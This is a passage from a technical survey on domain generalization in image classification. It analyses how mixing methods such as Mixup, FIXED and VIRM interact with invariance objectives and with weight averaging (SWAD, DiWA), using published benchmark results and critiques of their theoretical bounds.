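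ECTR scored 84.7% on PACS, compared with 81.5% for IRM in the same study and 85.5% for plain training in DomainBed, so this result is not evidence of progress on diversity shift. Its 97.3% on ColoredMNIST must come from an easier version of the dataset, because such a score would be impossible with a quarter of the labels flipped. None of these comparisons includes a mixing method, so they don't show how Mixup or MixStyle would perform when both types of shift occur together.

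## Combining mixing with invariance objectives

Mixing changes the examples that a network trains on, while an invariance objective changes what the loss penalizes, so a method can use both. The combination may gain more than the two parts gain separately, if each repairs a weakness in the other, or less, if both remove the same errors. Finding out takes four scores $s$ from the same set-up:

$$\text{interaction}=s_{\text{both}}-s_{\text{mixing}}-s_{\text{invariance}}+s_{\text{plain}}.$$

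An interaction of zero means that the two gains add up. If the four scores are independent and equally uncertain, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a single score, so small interactions are hard to detect. A positive interaction doesn't guarantee a useful method. If mixing and invariance training each lower the score by two points when used alone, and the combination only matches plain training, the interaction is +4.

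Researchers have combined the two in three main ways:

- FIXED aligns the domains' features and then mixes them.
- VIRM adds noise to the features so that the domains overlap more, and then penalizes differences between domains.
- Consistency methods require the network to give the same answer before and after mixing.

### Aligning features, then mixing them

Lu and colleagues designed FIXED to reduce label conflict between domains. Suppose a feature is 0 for dogs and 2 for horses in photos, but 4 for dogs and 6 for horses in sketches. The midpoint between a photographed dog and a sketched dog is 2, the same value as a photographed horse, yet Mixup labels it "dog". If training first aligns the sketch features with the photo features, so that dogs are at 0 and horses at 2 in both domains, mixing two dogs gives 0.

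Each training step of FIXED goes as follows:

1. The network $G_f$ turns a batch of images into features $z$, taken from the layer just before the classifier.
2. A domain classifier $G_d$ tries to identify each image's domain from its unmixed features. A "gradient reversal" layer flips the sign of the training signal that passes back to $G_f$, so $G_f$ learns to hide the domain. This is the DANN part.
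3. The program shuffles the batch and blends each example's features and class label with its partner's. It does not blend the domain labels.
4. The classifier $G_y$ predicts the class from the blended features.

The loss averages the following over pairs of examples and mixing weights:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}}\big(G_y(\lambda z_1+(1-\lambda)z_2),\;\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2\big)+\ell_d\big(G_d(R_\eta(z_1)),\,D_1\big).$$

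$R_\eta$ is the reversal layer with strength $\eta$, and $D_1$ is the domain of the first example. The first term is a margin loss, which replaces the usual classification loss. For an example of class $y$, it combines one penalty for each wrong class $k$:

$$\max\left\{0,\;\gamma+\frac{h_k-h_y}{\lVert\nabla h_k-\nabla h_y\rVert}\right\}.$$

Here $h_k$ is the network's score for class $k$. The fraction approximates the distance to the boundary between the two classes and is negative on the correct side. The penalty is therefore zero only if the example lies at least $\gamma$ inside its own class. Pushing classes apart this way leaves more room for blends that don't fall in a third class.

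#### Results on PACS

The margin loss helps even without mixing or alignment, so a fair comparison must include it everywhere. Lu and colleagues ran this comparison on PACS with a ResNet-18:

| Method | Usual loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 81.22% | 82.46% |
| DANN | 81.46% | 83.30% |
| Mixup | 80.94% | 83.32% |
| DANN and feature mixing (FIXED) | – | 85.74% |

With the margin loss, DANN gains 0.84 points over plain training, Mixup gains 0.86 and the combination gains 3.28. The interaction is

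$$85.74-83.32-83.30+82.46=+1.58\text{ points},$$

or about half of the combination's gain. The margin loss also works better with Mixup, where it adds 2.38 points, than with plain training, where it adds 1.24. This fits the idea that it makes blends less harmful.

The interaction is smallest on sketches (+0.5), where FIXED helps most, and larger on paintings (+0.9), photos (+2.1) and cartoons (+2.8). On sketches, FIXED beats plain training with the margin loss by 6.7 points, but Mixup alone gains 4.5 points and DANN alone gains 1.7. On photos, DANN and Mixup each lower accuracy when used alone, and FIXED is only 0.2 points above plain training. The positive interaction there means that combining the methods avoids these losses.

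The 1.58-point figure doesn't isolate the effect of combining the methods, because Mixup in the table blends pixels while FIXED blends features. An exact comparison would blend the same features without DANN. In a separate chart, Manifold Mixup does slightly better than Mixup on pixels, so part of the 1.58 points may come from blending features instead of pixels. Any such gain should be subtracted from the interaction.

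The table also has no error bars. If the runs varied about as much as the PACS runs in DomainBed, the interaction's standard error would be roughly 0.85, so the estimate of 1.58 would be less than two standard errors from zero. The result is encouraging but doesn't establish that aligning and mixing reinforce each other.

#### Recognizing activities from sensors

FIXED's largest gains are in recognizing activities such as walking or sitting from body-worn sensors. Lu and colleagues held out groups of people, positions on the body or entire datasets. Holding out an entire dataset is the hardest test. It uses four datasets as domains and the six activities they share, including walking upstairs and lying down.

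| Unseen domain | Plain training | Mixup | DANN | FIXED | FIXED's gain beyond the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of people | 69.66% | 69.93% | 71.63% | 76.58% | +4.68 |
| Body position | 30.56% | 35.98% | 32.56% | 38.37% | +0.39 |
| Dataset | 33.32% | 37.03% | 41.24% | 49.96% | +5.01 |

The last column applies the interaction formula, but because only FIXED uses the margin loss here, the result combines the interaction with the margin loss's own effect. For body positions, the result is only 0.39 points even with that effect included. If the margin loss helps there as it did on PACS, the true interaction is negative.

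The results averaged for unseen datasets also differ widely, with extra gains of about +6, −10, +4 and +20 points on the four test datasets. The +20 is partly due to Mixup falling to 23.1% on that dataset, where plain training scored 32.9%. With only three trials per method, these figures are weak evidence about a typical interaction. Lu and colleagues also tuned each method and reported its best results, and FIXED has four settings of its own to tune. One of them, the adversarial strength $\eta$, lowers accuracy when it is too high.

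#### Replacing DANN with CORAL

Lu and colleagues also tested a version that replaced DANN with CORAL and left out the margin loss, which removes the main confounder. It beat both CORAL alone and Mixup alone on OfficeHome and on unseen groups of people. On OfficeHome, it nearly matched FIXED's 64.75%, while plain training scored 62.96%, CORAL 63.37% and Mixup 62.11%. The combination therefore gained about two points more than the sum of the separate effects of CORAL and Mixup, though the Mixup baseline again blended pixels.

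On unseen people, CORAL alone lowered accuracy from 69.66% to 66.62%. Combining it with Mixup gave higher accuracy than Mixup alone (69.93%), so the interaction between the two must be above three points. Most of that may only be recovery of the accuracy lost with CORAL alone.

FIXED has no published test on ColoredMNIST or a similar dataset with a reversed cue. That matters because DANN can encourage a network to discard shape and keep colour, and mixing the remaining features can't recover the shape information.

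### Widening the overlap, then penalizing differences

IRM can compare how a feature relates to the label only where the domains' features overlap. *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) therefore widens the overlap before applying an invariance penalty. Its method, VIRM, adds noise, like DSU, and keeps each example's label. It doesn't blend examples together, so it isn't strictly a mixing method.

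VIRM first computes an image's features $z$. A small network, shared by all domains, then estimates how much each feature can vary without changing the class. The method uses this estimate to generate ten noisy copies of the features:

$$\tilde z=z+d\odot\xi,\qquad \xi\sim N(0,\sigma^2(z)).$$

Each entry of $d$ is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so about a fifth of the features get no noise in a given copy. In the version that worked best, the objective is

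$$\sum_e\tilde R_e+\beta\operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)+\alpha L_\phi,$$

where $\tilde R_e$ is the loss on the noisy features of domain $e$ and $R_e$ is the loss on its original features. The V-REx penalty in the middle therefore acts on the original features only. The last term trains the small network:

$$L_\phi=-\tfrac12\sum(1+\log\sigma^2-\sigma^2)+\tfrac{1}{2n}\sum_i\lVert\hat z_i-z_i\rVert^2.$$

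Its first part is smallest when every noise variance is 1. Its second part trains a decoder to reconstruct the features $\hat z$ from the noise.

The noise spreads each domain out in all directions rather than pushing photos towards sketches in particular. This creates overlap in the same way as the random terms in Mixup. Zhu and colleagues' density plots show more overlap after augmentation, but they cover only one class, cars in VLCS.

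#### Results on ColoredMNIST

Zhu and colleagues tested the parts separately on ColoredMNIST. The middle columns show how often colour agrees with the label in the held-out test domain.

| Noise | V-REx penalty | 90% | 80% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | none | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| yes | none | 49.7 | 54.8 | 9.8 | 38.1 |
| no | original features | 50.2 | 50.5 | 10.1 | 36.9 |
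| yes | original features | 50.6 | 59.7 | 10.1 | 40.1 |
| yes | noisy features | 50.2 | 57.6 | 10.1 | 39.3 |
| yes | both | 50.2 | 50.1 | 10.2 | 36.9 |

On average, noise alone adds 1.4 points and the penalty alone adds 0.2, while the two together add 3.4, which is 1.8 more than the sum of their separate gains. Applying the penalty to both kinds of features removes almost all of the gain.

But the gain comes almost entirely from the domain with 80% agreement, where the interaction is +4.5. In the reversed domain, all six versions score about 10%, as a network that predicts from colour alone would. VIRM therefore didn't solve the problem that ColoredMNIST poses.

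Even 59.7% is a poor score, since a network that uses only shape can reach 75%. Zhu and colleagues selected settings by leave-one-domain-out validation, which probably explains the low scores. When the 80% domain is the test domain, this method trains on the 90% domain and validates on the 10% domain, then swaps the two. A network that learns to predict from colour scores 10% in validation, while one that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the method favours settings that learn very little. When the 10% domain is the test domain, colour predicts the label in the same direction in the other two domains, so validation favours networks that rely on colour.

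Scores like these can depend on a few lucky runs. If one run in three learned to use shape and the other two stayed at chance, the average would be about 58%, which is close to VIRM's result. The table has no error bars, so we can't rule this out.

In a second test, with the 90% domain held out, the same noise added 2.7 points to IRM and 2.1 to IB-IRM, a variant that also compresses the features. Scores in the 80% domain didn't improve, and the reversed domain again stayed at 10%. Since noise alone adds 1.4 points, its interactions with IRM and IB-IRM are only +1.3 and +0.7.

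#### Results on photos and drawings

On four DomainBed datasets, all with a ResNet-18, VIRM did better than its ColoredMNIST results would suggest:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.8 | 75.8 | 60.6 | 38.8 |
| Inter-domain Mixup | 79.2 | 76.2 | 61.7 | 42.1 |
| MixStyle | 82.6 | 75.2 | 59.6 | 40.9 |
| V-REx | 80.2 | 75.3 | 59.5 | 43.2 |
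| VIRM | 82.6 | 77.5 | 63.3 | 44.3 |

Zhu and colleagues report 83.3% for VIRM on PACS in their main table but 82.6%, the average of the four domain scores, in their detailed results. The higher figure matches the score on paintings and may be a copying error. At 82.6%, VIRM ties with MixStyle on PACS instead of leading every method in the comparison.

Zhu and colleagues didn't test the noise without V-REx, so how the two interact is unknown. On TerraIncognita, V-REx alone gained 4.4 points over plain training, compared with 5.5 for VIRM. On VLCS and OfficeHome, V-REx alone scored below plain training, so VIRM's improvement must come from the noise or from combining it with V-REx. Zhu and colleagues also took most of the baseline scores from an earlier paper, which makes small differences less reliable.

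#### Does the error bound count copies as new data?

Zhu and colleagues support VIRM with a bound on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. A lower value guarantees a smaller difference between training error and error on new data from the same distribution. For linear models with weights of length at most 1, trained on $m$ independent examples with feature vectors of length at most $B$, the standard bound is $\sqrt{B^2/m}$. For VIRM they obtain

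$$\sqrt{\frac{B^2+k}{n}},$$

where $k$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of examples after augmentation. They conclude that the guarantee improves because $n$ is larger than $m$.

This can't be right as a statement about new data, because with enough noisy copies the expression approaches zero even if all of them come from one photo. The proof gives each copy an independent random sign, as if it were a separately sampled image. Copies of the same image are not independent, so they have to share a sign.

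The calculation is easy to redo. With $U$ copies of each example and noise of variance 1 on every feature, the sum of an example's copies has an expected squared length of at most $U^2B^2+Uk$. Adding over $m$ examples, taking the square root and dividing by the $mU$ copies gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{m(U^2B^2+Uk)}}{mU}=\sqrt{\frac{B^2+k/U}{m}}.$$

The corrected bound is never smaller than the standard bound without augmentation, and approaches it as the number of copies grows. For example, with 6,000 images, 512 features, $B^2=512$ and ten copies, the standard bound is 0.29, Zhu and colleagues' bound is 0.13 and the corrected bound is 0.31.

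Noise may still improve generalization by making the classifier smoother, but this bound doesn't capture that effect. Even a correct version of the bound would apply only to new data from the training domains, so it couldn't explain better accuracy on an unseen domain.

### Requiring the same answer before and after mixing

The third design uses mixing to define what the network should ignore. *Domain Generalization with Interpolation Robustness* (Palakkadavath, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2023) pairs two images of the same class from different domains and requires every point on a path between their features to have that class. An earlier version appeared in 2022 as *Improving Domain Generalization with Interpolation Robustness*.

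For features $z$ and $z'$, the path is

$$\hat z=z+w\,T(z'-z),\qquad 0\le w\le1.$$

If $T$ leaves its input unchanged, this is ordinary feature mixing along a straight line. In the main version $T$ is a small neural network, which gives the method more freedom in choosing the direction. The full loss is

$$\ell(C(z),y)+\lambda_{\text{int}}\Big[\ell(C(\hat z),y)+\lVert T(z'-z)-(z'-z)\rVert^2\Big]+L_{\text{inv}}.$$

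$C$ is the classifier, and $L_{\text{inv}}$ is an optional invariance objective. The squared term keeps the end of the path close to $z'$. The method computes features, classifies the originals, then builds and classifies several points along the path. Both images have the same class, so the labels don't need blending.

One of the invariance objectives is DIRT, a 2021 method that trains a generative network to translate images between domains and then requires an image and its translation to have similar features. The supplement to *Domain Generalization with Interpolation Robustness* reports all four scores needed for the interaction, at several sizes of training set. On PACS with a ResNet-18, the results were:

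| Training data used | Plain training | Interpolation | DIRT | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.25% | 82.92% | 82.81% | 84.03% | −1.45 |
| 20% | 69.17% | 72.62% | 73.02% | 74.63% | −1.84 |
| 10% | 64.77% | 68.66% | 66.58% | 70.56% | +0.09 |
| 5% | 58.53% | 61.29% | 59.98% | 64.80% | +2.06 |

The combination is the most accurate at every training set size, but with all the data its gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. The two methods seem to correct some of the same errors. On sketches, interpolation adds 5.2 points, DIRT adds 9.5, and the two together add only 9.9. On paintings, interpolation alone reaches 83.2% and the combination 82.8%. In each of these domains the combination roughly matches the better of the two methods, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which one will work.

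Palakkadavath and colleagues argue that interpolation matters more when data are scarce, because DIRT's generative network then produces incoherent translations. The trend in the table fits this, but the evidence for a positive interaction is weak. If the runs are independent, their standard errors imply an interaction of −1.45 ± 0.5 with all the data and +2.06 ± 2.4 with 5% of it, so only the negative value is clearly different from zero.

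VLCS shows a similar pattern, with an interaction of −0.9 on the full data and +1.9 on 5% of it. On OfficeHome, the interaction is +0.4 on the full data and +1.3 on 10%. On RotatedMNIST, it is −4.6 on the full data, mainly because DIRT alone reaches 98.75%, which leaves almost nothing to improve.

Some of the gain credited to interpolation may come from how the algorithm samples examples. On the full VLCS data, the best weight $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ was 0.0001, which makes the interpolation loss almost irrelevant, yet accuracy rose by 1.4 points over plain training, about three standard errors. Unlike plain training, the algorithm draws pairs of examples from the same class and different domains. This may be another case where a pairing rule helps without any blending, but the experiments include no control for it.

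The supplement also reports that interpolation reduced the Wasserstein distance between features from different PACS domains, both among the training domains and between the training and test domains. This supports the claim that mixing can narrow a feature gap. However, the distance depends on the scale of the features, so a network can halve it by halving all its features, without changing any predictions.

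#### Swapping styles and penalizing the change

A more direct form of consistency compares the features themselves. Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, replace each image's channel means and standard deviations with those of another image in the batch. They call this StyleMix, although it swaps styles completely and doesn't blend them. They then compare the original features $z$ with the restyled features $\tilde z$ using VICReg, a loss with three parts:

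- $\lVert z-\tilde z\rVert^2$ penalizes any change caused by the new style.
- $\frac1D\sum_j\max(0,\gamma-\sigma_j)$ penalizes each of the $D$ features whose standard deviation $\sigma_j$ across the batch falls below $\gamma$.
- $\frac1D\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2$ penalizes covariance between different features, so that they don't all carry the same information.

The second part guards against the collapse that strong alignment can cause, because collapsed features have a standard deviation of zero.

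The full method, HCD, first passes the features through a gate that can mute individual channels. Classification uses the original images, and the consistency loss compares them with their restyled versions. Other loss terms reduce the domain information in the gated features, preserve class information and keep the gate sparse. The weights of these terms rise gradually during training so that the network can learn basic features first.

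Pei and colleagues tested several invariance objectives on networks prepared with HCD and on networks prepared with plain training. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, V-REx scored 86.6% after HCD and 71.6% after plain training, and IRM scored 84.3% and 75.7%, respectively. On iWildCam, which contains wildlife photos from 323 camera sites, HCD raised V-REx from 28.8% to 31.6% and IRM from 28.8% to 32.9%.

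These are large gains, but they may have little to do with combining mixing and invariance. HCD adds five loss terms and a gate to ordinary classification training, and Pei and colleagues do not remove StyleMix or VICReg separately. They also don't report HCD without a further invariance objective, so the interaction can't be calculated. Their claim that a perfect consistency loss guarantees invariance is too strong, because the guarantee covers only styles that occur in training batches, and a new hospital's stain may not be among them.

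### Blends that need no label

Mixing can also show where a network should be smooth, without supplying any new training labels. Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, average one image from each training domain with random weights to obtain $\tilde x$. They don't classify this blend. They only penalize how fast the features $\phi$ change around it:

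$$\frac1T\sum_t R_t+\lambda_0 L_{\text{inv}}+\lambda_1E_{\tilde x}\left\lVert\frac{\partial\phi(\tilde x)}{\partial\tilde x}\right\rVert_F.$$

$T$ is the number of training domains, and each $R_t$ gives every class equal weight. The invariance objective uses the original images. Shui and colleagues added the smoothness penalty to plain training and to three invariance objectives, so nine interactions can be calculated from their results. The table shows the accuracy gain from adding the penalty, with the interaction in brackets.

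| Dataset | Plain training | DANN | C-DANN | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | +3.6 | +4.6 (+1.0) | +5.5 (+1.9) | +6.2 (+2.6) |
| PACS | +2.0 | +2.4 (+0.4) | +3.0 (+1.0) | +3.4 (+1.4) |
| OfficeHome | +1.2 | +2.2 (+1.0) | +2.8 (+1.6) | +2.3 (+1.1) |

All nine interactions are positive, so this is the most consistent evidence that the two kinds of method can reinforce each other. The values are not independent, because all the comparisons on a dataset share the same two plain-training scores. Even with the penalty, IRM on PACS still scores below plain training, at 76.0% against 77.7%.

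The most striking gain is in ColoredMNIST's reversed domain, where IRM's accuracy rose from 40.7% to 51.2%. Plain training rose only from 26.8% to 29.1%, so the interaction is +8.2 points. But IRM's score without the penalty had a standard deviation of 10.5 points over five runs, which gives the interaction a standard error of almost five points. The final score is also at about chance, so it doesn't show that the network learned to use shape.

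Shui and colleagues explain the benefit with a bound on the test error, in which $\kappa$ is the largest difference between training domains' features within a class:

$$\text{average training error}+\kappa+a\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance from the test domain to the nearest training domain, measured on the inputs within each class, and $a$ measures how strongly the features can differ between inputs. Alignment reduces $\kappa$ and smoothness reduces $a$, so the two methods address different terms. However, a strong enough smoothness penalty would make the features constant, and raising the penalty too far did reduce accuracy on PACS.

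The bound is uninformative for an ordinary network. It uses total variation distance, which is 1 whenever two distributions don't overlap. Photos and sketches hardly overlap as images, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1. An ordinary network also gives each image a single feature vector, so $a$ is exactly 1 unless every image has the same features. Shui and colleagues avoid this by treating the features as slightly random. The experiments are more persuasive than the theory, but they don't test whether applying the same smoothness penalty at the original images works as well as applying it at blends, so the gain may come from smoothness alone.

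### Where to apply the penalty

An invariance penalty works by detecting differences between domains, and mixing examples across domains makes those differences smaller. If the penalty is computed only on mixed examples, it can fail to remove the misleading feature it is meant to remove.

The two-bit version of ColoredMNIST shows how much this can matter. There, the best multiplier for colour is 0.6 in one training domain and 0.8 in the other, and a network that uses the compromise of 0.7 has an IRM penalty of 0.039. Now blend the colour and label of each example with those of a random example from the other domain, and assign the blend to the domain with the larger weight. If that weight is uniform between ½ and 1, the best multiplier in the first domain becomes

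$$\frac{\frac{7}{12}\times0.6+\frac{1}{12}\times0.8}{\frac{7}{12}+\frac{1}{12}}=0.625,$$

and in the second it becomes 0.775. The blended colours also vary less than the originals, which weakens the gradient further. The IRM penalty falls to 0.0098, a quarter of its original value, although the network relies on colour exactly as much as before.

In general, blending with the other domain multiplies this penalty by $(2\bar\theta-1)^2$, where $\bar\theta$ is the average of the larger mixing weight. The same factor applies to the difference in means that CORAL penalizes. The factor is 0.64 at $\alpha=0.2$ and 0.25 at $\alpha=1$. A larger penalty weight can compensate for moderate blending. But when all blends are half and half, the two domains produce identical blends, so the penalty is zero for any network and increasing its weight has no effect.

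It is therefore safer to compute the invariance penalty on unmixed features and use the blends only for classification or smoothness. FIXED does this by giving its domain classifier the features before mixing, and Shui and colleagues apply their invariance objectives to the original images. Zhu and colleagues' ablation also favors the original features, with 40.1% when V-REx is applied to them and 39.3% when it is applied to the noisy ones. That difference comes almost entirely from one test domain, and VIRM's noise doesn't blend domains, so the ablation only weakly supports the calculation above.

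Consistency losses are an exception because they compare an image with an altered version of itself and depend on mixing to create the difference they penalize. Stronger mixing makes the penalty stricter, as long as the altered image still belongs to the same class.

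## Combining mixing and invariance with weight averaging

Weight averaging produces a single network by averaging the parameters of several trained networks, or of one network at many points during its training. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. Because averaging changes neither the training examples nor the loss, a researcher can add it to any mixing method or invariance objective. On five DomainBed datasets (PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet), it improves on plain training by two to three points, more than Mixup or CORAL does. It is less clear whether Mixup or CORAL still helps when combined with averaging, and the most direct test covers only one test domain.

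### Averaging along one run

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages a network's weights from every training step within a chosen window. The window opens when validation loss on the training domains has not improved for three checks. It closes when that loss has stayed at least 30% above its opening level for six checks (20% on VLCS), a sign of overfitting. Average accuracy over the five datasets was 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for plain training in DomainBed.

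Part of that difference comes from longer training. Cha and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet instead of the usual 5,000, which alone raised the accuracy of plain training from 40.9% to 44.0%. Their rerun of plain training averaged 64.2% over the five datasets, so the gain from SWAD is closer to 2.7 points.

A simpler rule works nearly as well. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, started averaging at a step $t_0$ near the beginning of training and never stopped:

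$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{i=t_0}^{t}\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after step $i$. This moving average has no settings to tune in practice, and it raised average accuracy from 64.0% to 66.5%.

Weight averaging also makes it easier to choose a checkpoint. During ordinary training, accuracy on the unseen domain fluctuates while validation accuracy barely changes. On TerraIncognita with one of the wildlife cameras held out, the rank correlation between validation and test accuracy along a run was 0.21 without averaging and 0.90 with it. For the camera with the weakest correlation, it rose from 0.03 to 0.52. Some of the gain from averaging may therefore come from picking better checkpoints. The correlation across separately trained networks stayed poor, so validation accuracy is still unreliable for choosing between runs.

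Averaging improves accuracy even without a shift between domains. When Arpit and colleagues pooled all four PACS domains and tested on held-out images from the same pool, averaging raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.8%. On OfficeHome, it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 83.6%, a larger gain than the four points on that dataset's unseen domains. A gain from averaging on an unseen domain is therefore not evidence that the domains have moved closer together.

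Ensembling averages the predictions of several networks instead of their weights. An ensemble of six separately trained networks scored 66.8%, and an ensemble of six moving averages scored 68.0%. The drawback is that every image has to go through six networks.

### Averaging across runs

Ramé and colleagues' DiWA (Diverse Weight Averaging) averages the weights of networks from separate training runs. The standard version uses the 20 networks that DomainBed's hyperparameter search already trains.

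Averaging the weights of separate runs can fail completely if the runs start from different initial weights. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute $r(x)-r(-x)$, where $r(z)=\max(0,z)$, so that its output is $x$. One unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the other has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Swapping the units leaves the function unchanged but flips the sign of every weight, so the average of the two networks has all its weights at zero and outputs zero for every input. Similarly, two runs from different random starts can learn similar features in a different order, and averaging their weights then destroys those features.

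Runs that start from the same pretrained network and use similar settings usually stay close enough to avoid this. A short calculation shows why closeness matters. If $\bar\theta$ is the average of the weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$, then near $\bar\theta$ each network's output is approximately

$$f(\theta_m)\approx f(\bar\theta)+\nabla f(\bar\theta)^\top(\theta_m-\bar\theta).$$

The differences $\theta_m-\bar\theta$ sum to zero, so averaging the networks' outputs gives $f(\bar\theta)$ to first order. A weight average of nearby networks therefore approximates their ensemble, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between them.

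Ramé and colleagues tested both conditions on OfficeHome with the Art domain held out, where plain training scored 62.9%. Every network started from the same ImageNet weights except in the final classifier layer. The table shows accuracy with 20 runs.

| Runs | Weights averaged | Predictions averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting classifier, similar settings | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Different starting classifiers, similar settings | 65.0% | 67.5% |
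| Same starting classifier, widely varying settings | 56.6% | 64.3% |

Starting the networks from different classifiers helped the ensemble by making their errors less alike, but it hurt the weight average. The weight average did much worse than plain training with DomainBed's full range of settings, in which the learning rate varies about thirtyfold.

Over all five datasets, the extra runs improve accuracy less than this table suggests. In Ramé and colleagues' own runs, plain training averaged 64.6%, a moving average along one run 66.6%, and a weight average of 20 runs 66.8%. Averaging across runs was better than the moving average on PACS (88.8% against 87.9%) but worse on TerraIncognita (48.9% against 49.9%), where including some bad runs lowered accuracy. The best result, 68.0%, came from averaging the weights of 60 runs that all started from a classifier trained in advance on frozen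 features.

### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

To explain when averaging works, Ramé and colleagues split the expected squared error of an average of $M$ networks into four parts:

$$E\Big[\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

- *Bias* is the difference between the correct answer and the average prediction over all possible training runs.
- *Variance* is how much a single run's prediction scatters around that average.
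- *Covariance* is how far two runs scatter in the same direction.
- *Locality*, the last term, grows with the distance $\bar\Delta$ between the networks' weights and their average.

Suppose the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance 0.10, so a single network has an expected error of 0.14. Averaging reduces the variance but not the bias. Averaging 20 separate runs with a covariance of 0.03 gives $0.04+0.005+0.0285\approx0.07$, about half the error of a single network. Twenty checkpoints from one run are more alike, so their covariance is higher. If it is 0.08, averaging them reduces the error only to about 0.12.

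Ramé and colleagues link variance to diversity shift. For a very wide network, and training images that barely resemble one another, the variance at a test input $x$ is approximately

$$\text{var}(x)\approx K(x,x)-\frac1\lambda\sum_i K(x,x_i)^2,$$

where $K$ is the network's own measure of similarity between inputs, the $x_i$ are the training inputs and $\lambda$ is the similarity of a training input to itself. If $x$ is unlike every training image, the sum is small and the variance is large, because the training data hardly constrain the prediction there. Averaged over the test set, the expression rises with the squared maximum mean discrepancy between training and test inputs.

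Correlation shift raises the bias instead. On ColoredMNIST, every run learns to follow colour, and the average of 20 such networks follows colour too.

The measured scores fit this. With training-domain validation, plain training scored 10.3% on the reversed domain, a moving average 10.0% and an average of 20 runs 10.6%. An ensemble did no better, at 9.9%, so incompatible weights don't explain the failure. When Ramé and colleagues used test data to choose models, plain training's score rose to 21.5% but the moving average's only to 10.2%, while IRM's published score is 58.5%.

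The link between variance and diversity shift is less secure. New kinds of input also create bias. For inputs that never occur in training, the derivation includes a "support mismatch" term for errors that all runs share. If every run mistakes sketched horses for dogs, averaging the runs won't correct the error. The assumption that training images barely resemble one another is also hard to accept for a dataset with hundreds of photos of dogs.

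The gains also don't grow with the measured shift. Ye and colleagues' estimates of diversity shift increase from OfficeHome to DomainNet, PACS and TerraIncognita, but averaging the weights of 20 runs improved accuracy by 3.6, 2.0, 3.3 and 0.6 points, respectively. Ensembles, which suffer less from a few bad runs, gained between 2.5 and 3.3 points on all four datasets. These results don't refute the theory, because the shift estimates are rough and the theory concerns squared error, not accuracy. But they suggest that the theory predicts where averaging fails better than it predicts how much averaging helps.

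### The flat-minimum explanation

Cha and colleagues had a different explanation. Training can end in a sharp minimum, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, or in a flat one, where it doesn't. A new domain changes the loss surface, and a network in the middle of a wide flat region should suffer less from the change. Their plots for PACS show plain training ending near the edge of such a region and the averaged weights near its centre. They also proved a bound of the form

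$$e_{\text{test}}(\theta)<\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\gamma}\hat e_{\text{train}}(\theta+\delta)+\tfrac12\,\overline{\text{Div}}+c.$$

The first term is the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights, which is low in a flat region. $\overline{\text{Div}}$ is the average distance between the training domains and the test domain, and $c$ depends on the number of images and the size of the model.

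Like Shui and colleagues' bound, this one gives very little information about domains as different as photos and sketches, because its second term alone is then close to 1, the largest possible loss. Ramé and colleagues object that flatness and the distance between domains are also separate terms, so a flatter minimum lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large or absent. But averaging does help without any shift, which weakens their objection.

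A stronger objection comes from sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seeks flat minima directly. On OfficeHome's Art domain, Ramé and colleagues found that SAM reached minima at least as flat as a moving average did, but with lower accuracy. Combining the two flattened the minima further but did not improve accuracy over the moving average alone. Adding SAM to DiWA with 20 runs lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 66.7%. They also found that checkpoints from a SAM run make more similar errors than those from a plain run, which would explain why averaging them helps less.

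The evidence conflicts on whether SWAD or SAM finds flatter minima, and flatness, like the gap between domains, depends on how it is measured. Cha and colleagues found SWAD's minima flatter than SAM's in every experiment on PACS, but they measured the average rise in loss at a fixed distance from the minimum, while Ramé and colleagues measured curvature.

Arpit and colleagues point out that the flat-minimum account doesn't easily explain why ensembles help, since an ensemble averages predictions and has no single set of weights that could lie in a flat region. Yet their ensemble of plain networks gained about as much as their moving average of weights.

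### Mixing or aligning inside each run

The decomposition also predicts when mixing and averaging should reinforce each other. Leaving locality aside, averaging $M$ networks reduces the squared error by

$$\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)(\text{var}-\text{cov})=\frac12\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)E\big[(f_1-f_2)^2\big],$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the predictions of two of the networks on the unseen domain. The gain depends only on how much the networks disagree. If every run uses Mixup, the interaction between Mixup and averaging is therefore positive when Mixup makes the runs disagree more than plain runs do, and negative when it makes them agree more. A method that only reduces bias has an interaction of zero. One that reduces variance by making all runs alike removes the same errors that averaging would have removed.

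#### The OfficeHome Art test

Ramé and colleagues compared plain training, inter-domain Mixup and CORAL, which matches feature means and covariances across domains. They tested each with no weight averaging, with a moving average of the weights, and with the weights averaged over 20 runs. The last two columns show the results of applying the interaction formula to their scores.

| Training | No averaging | Moving average | 20 runs | Interaction, moving average | Interaction, 20 runs |
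|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.9 ± 1.3 | 65.0 ± 0.2 | 67.3 ± 0.2 | – | – |
| Mixup | 63.1 ± 0.7 | 66.2 ± 0.3 | 67.8 ± 0.6 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
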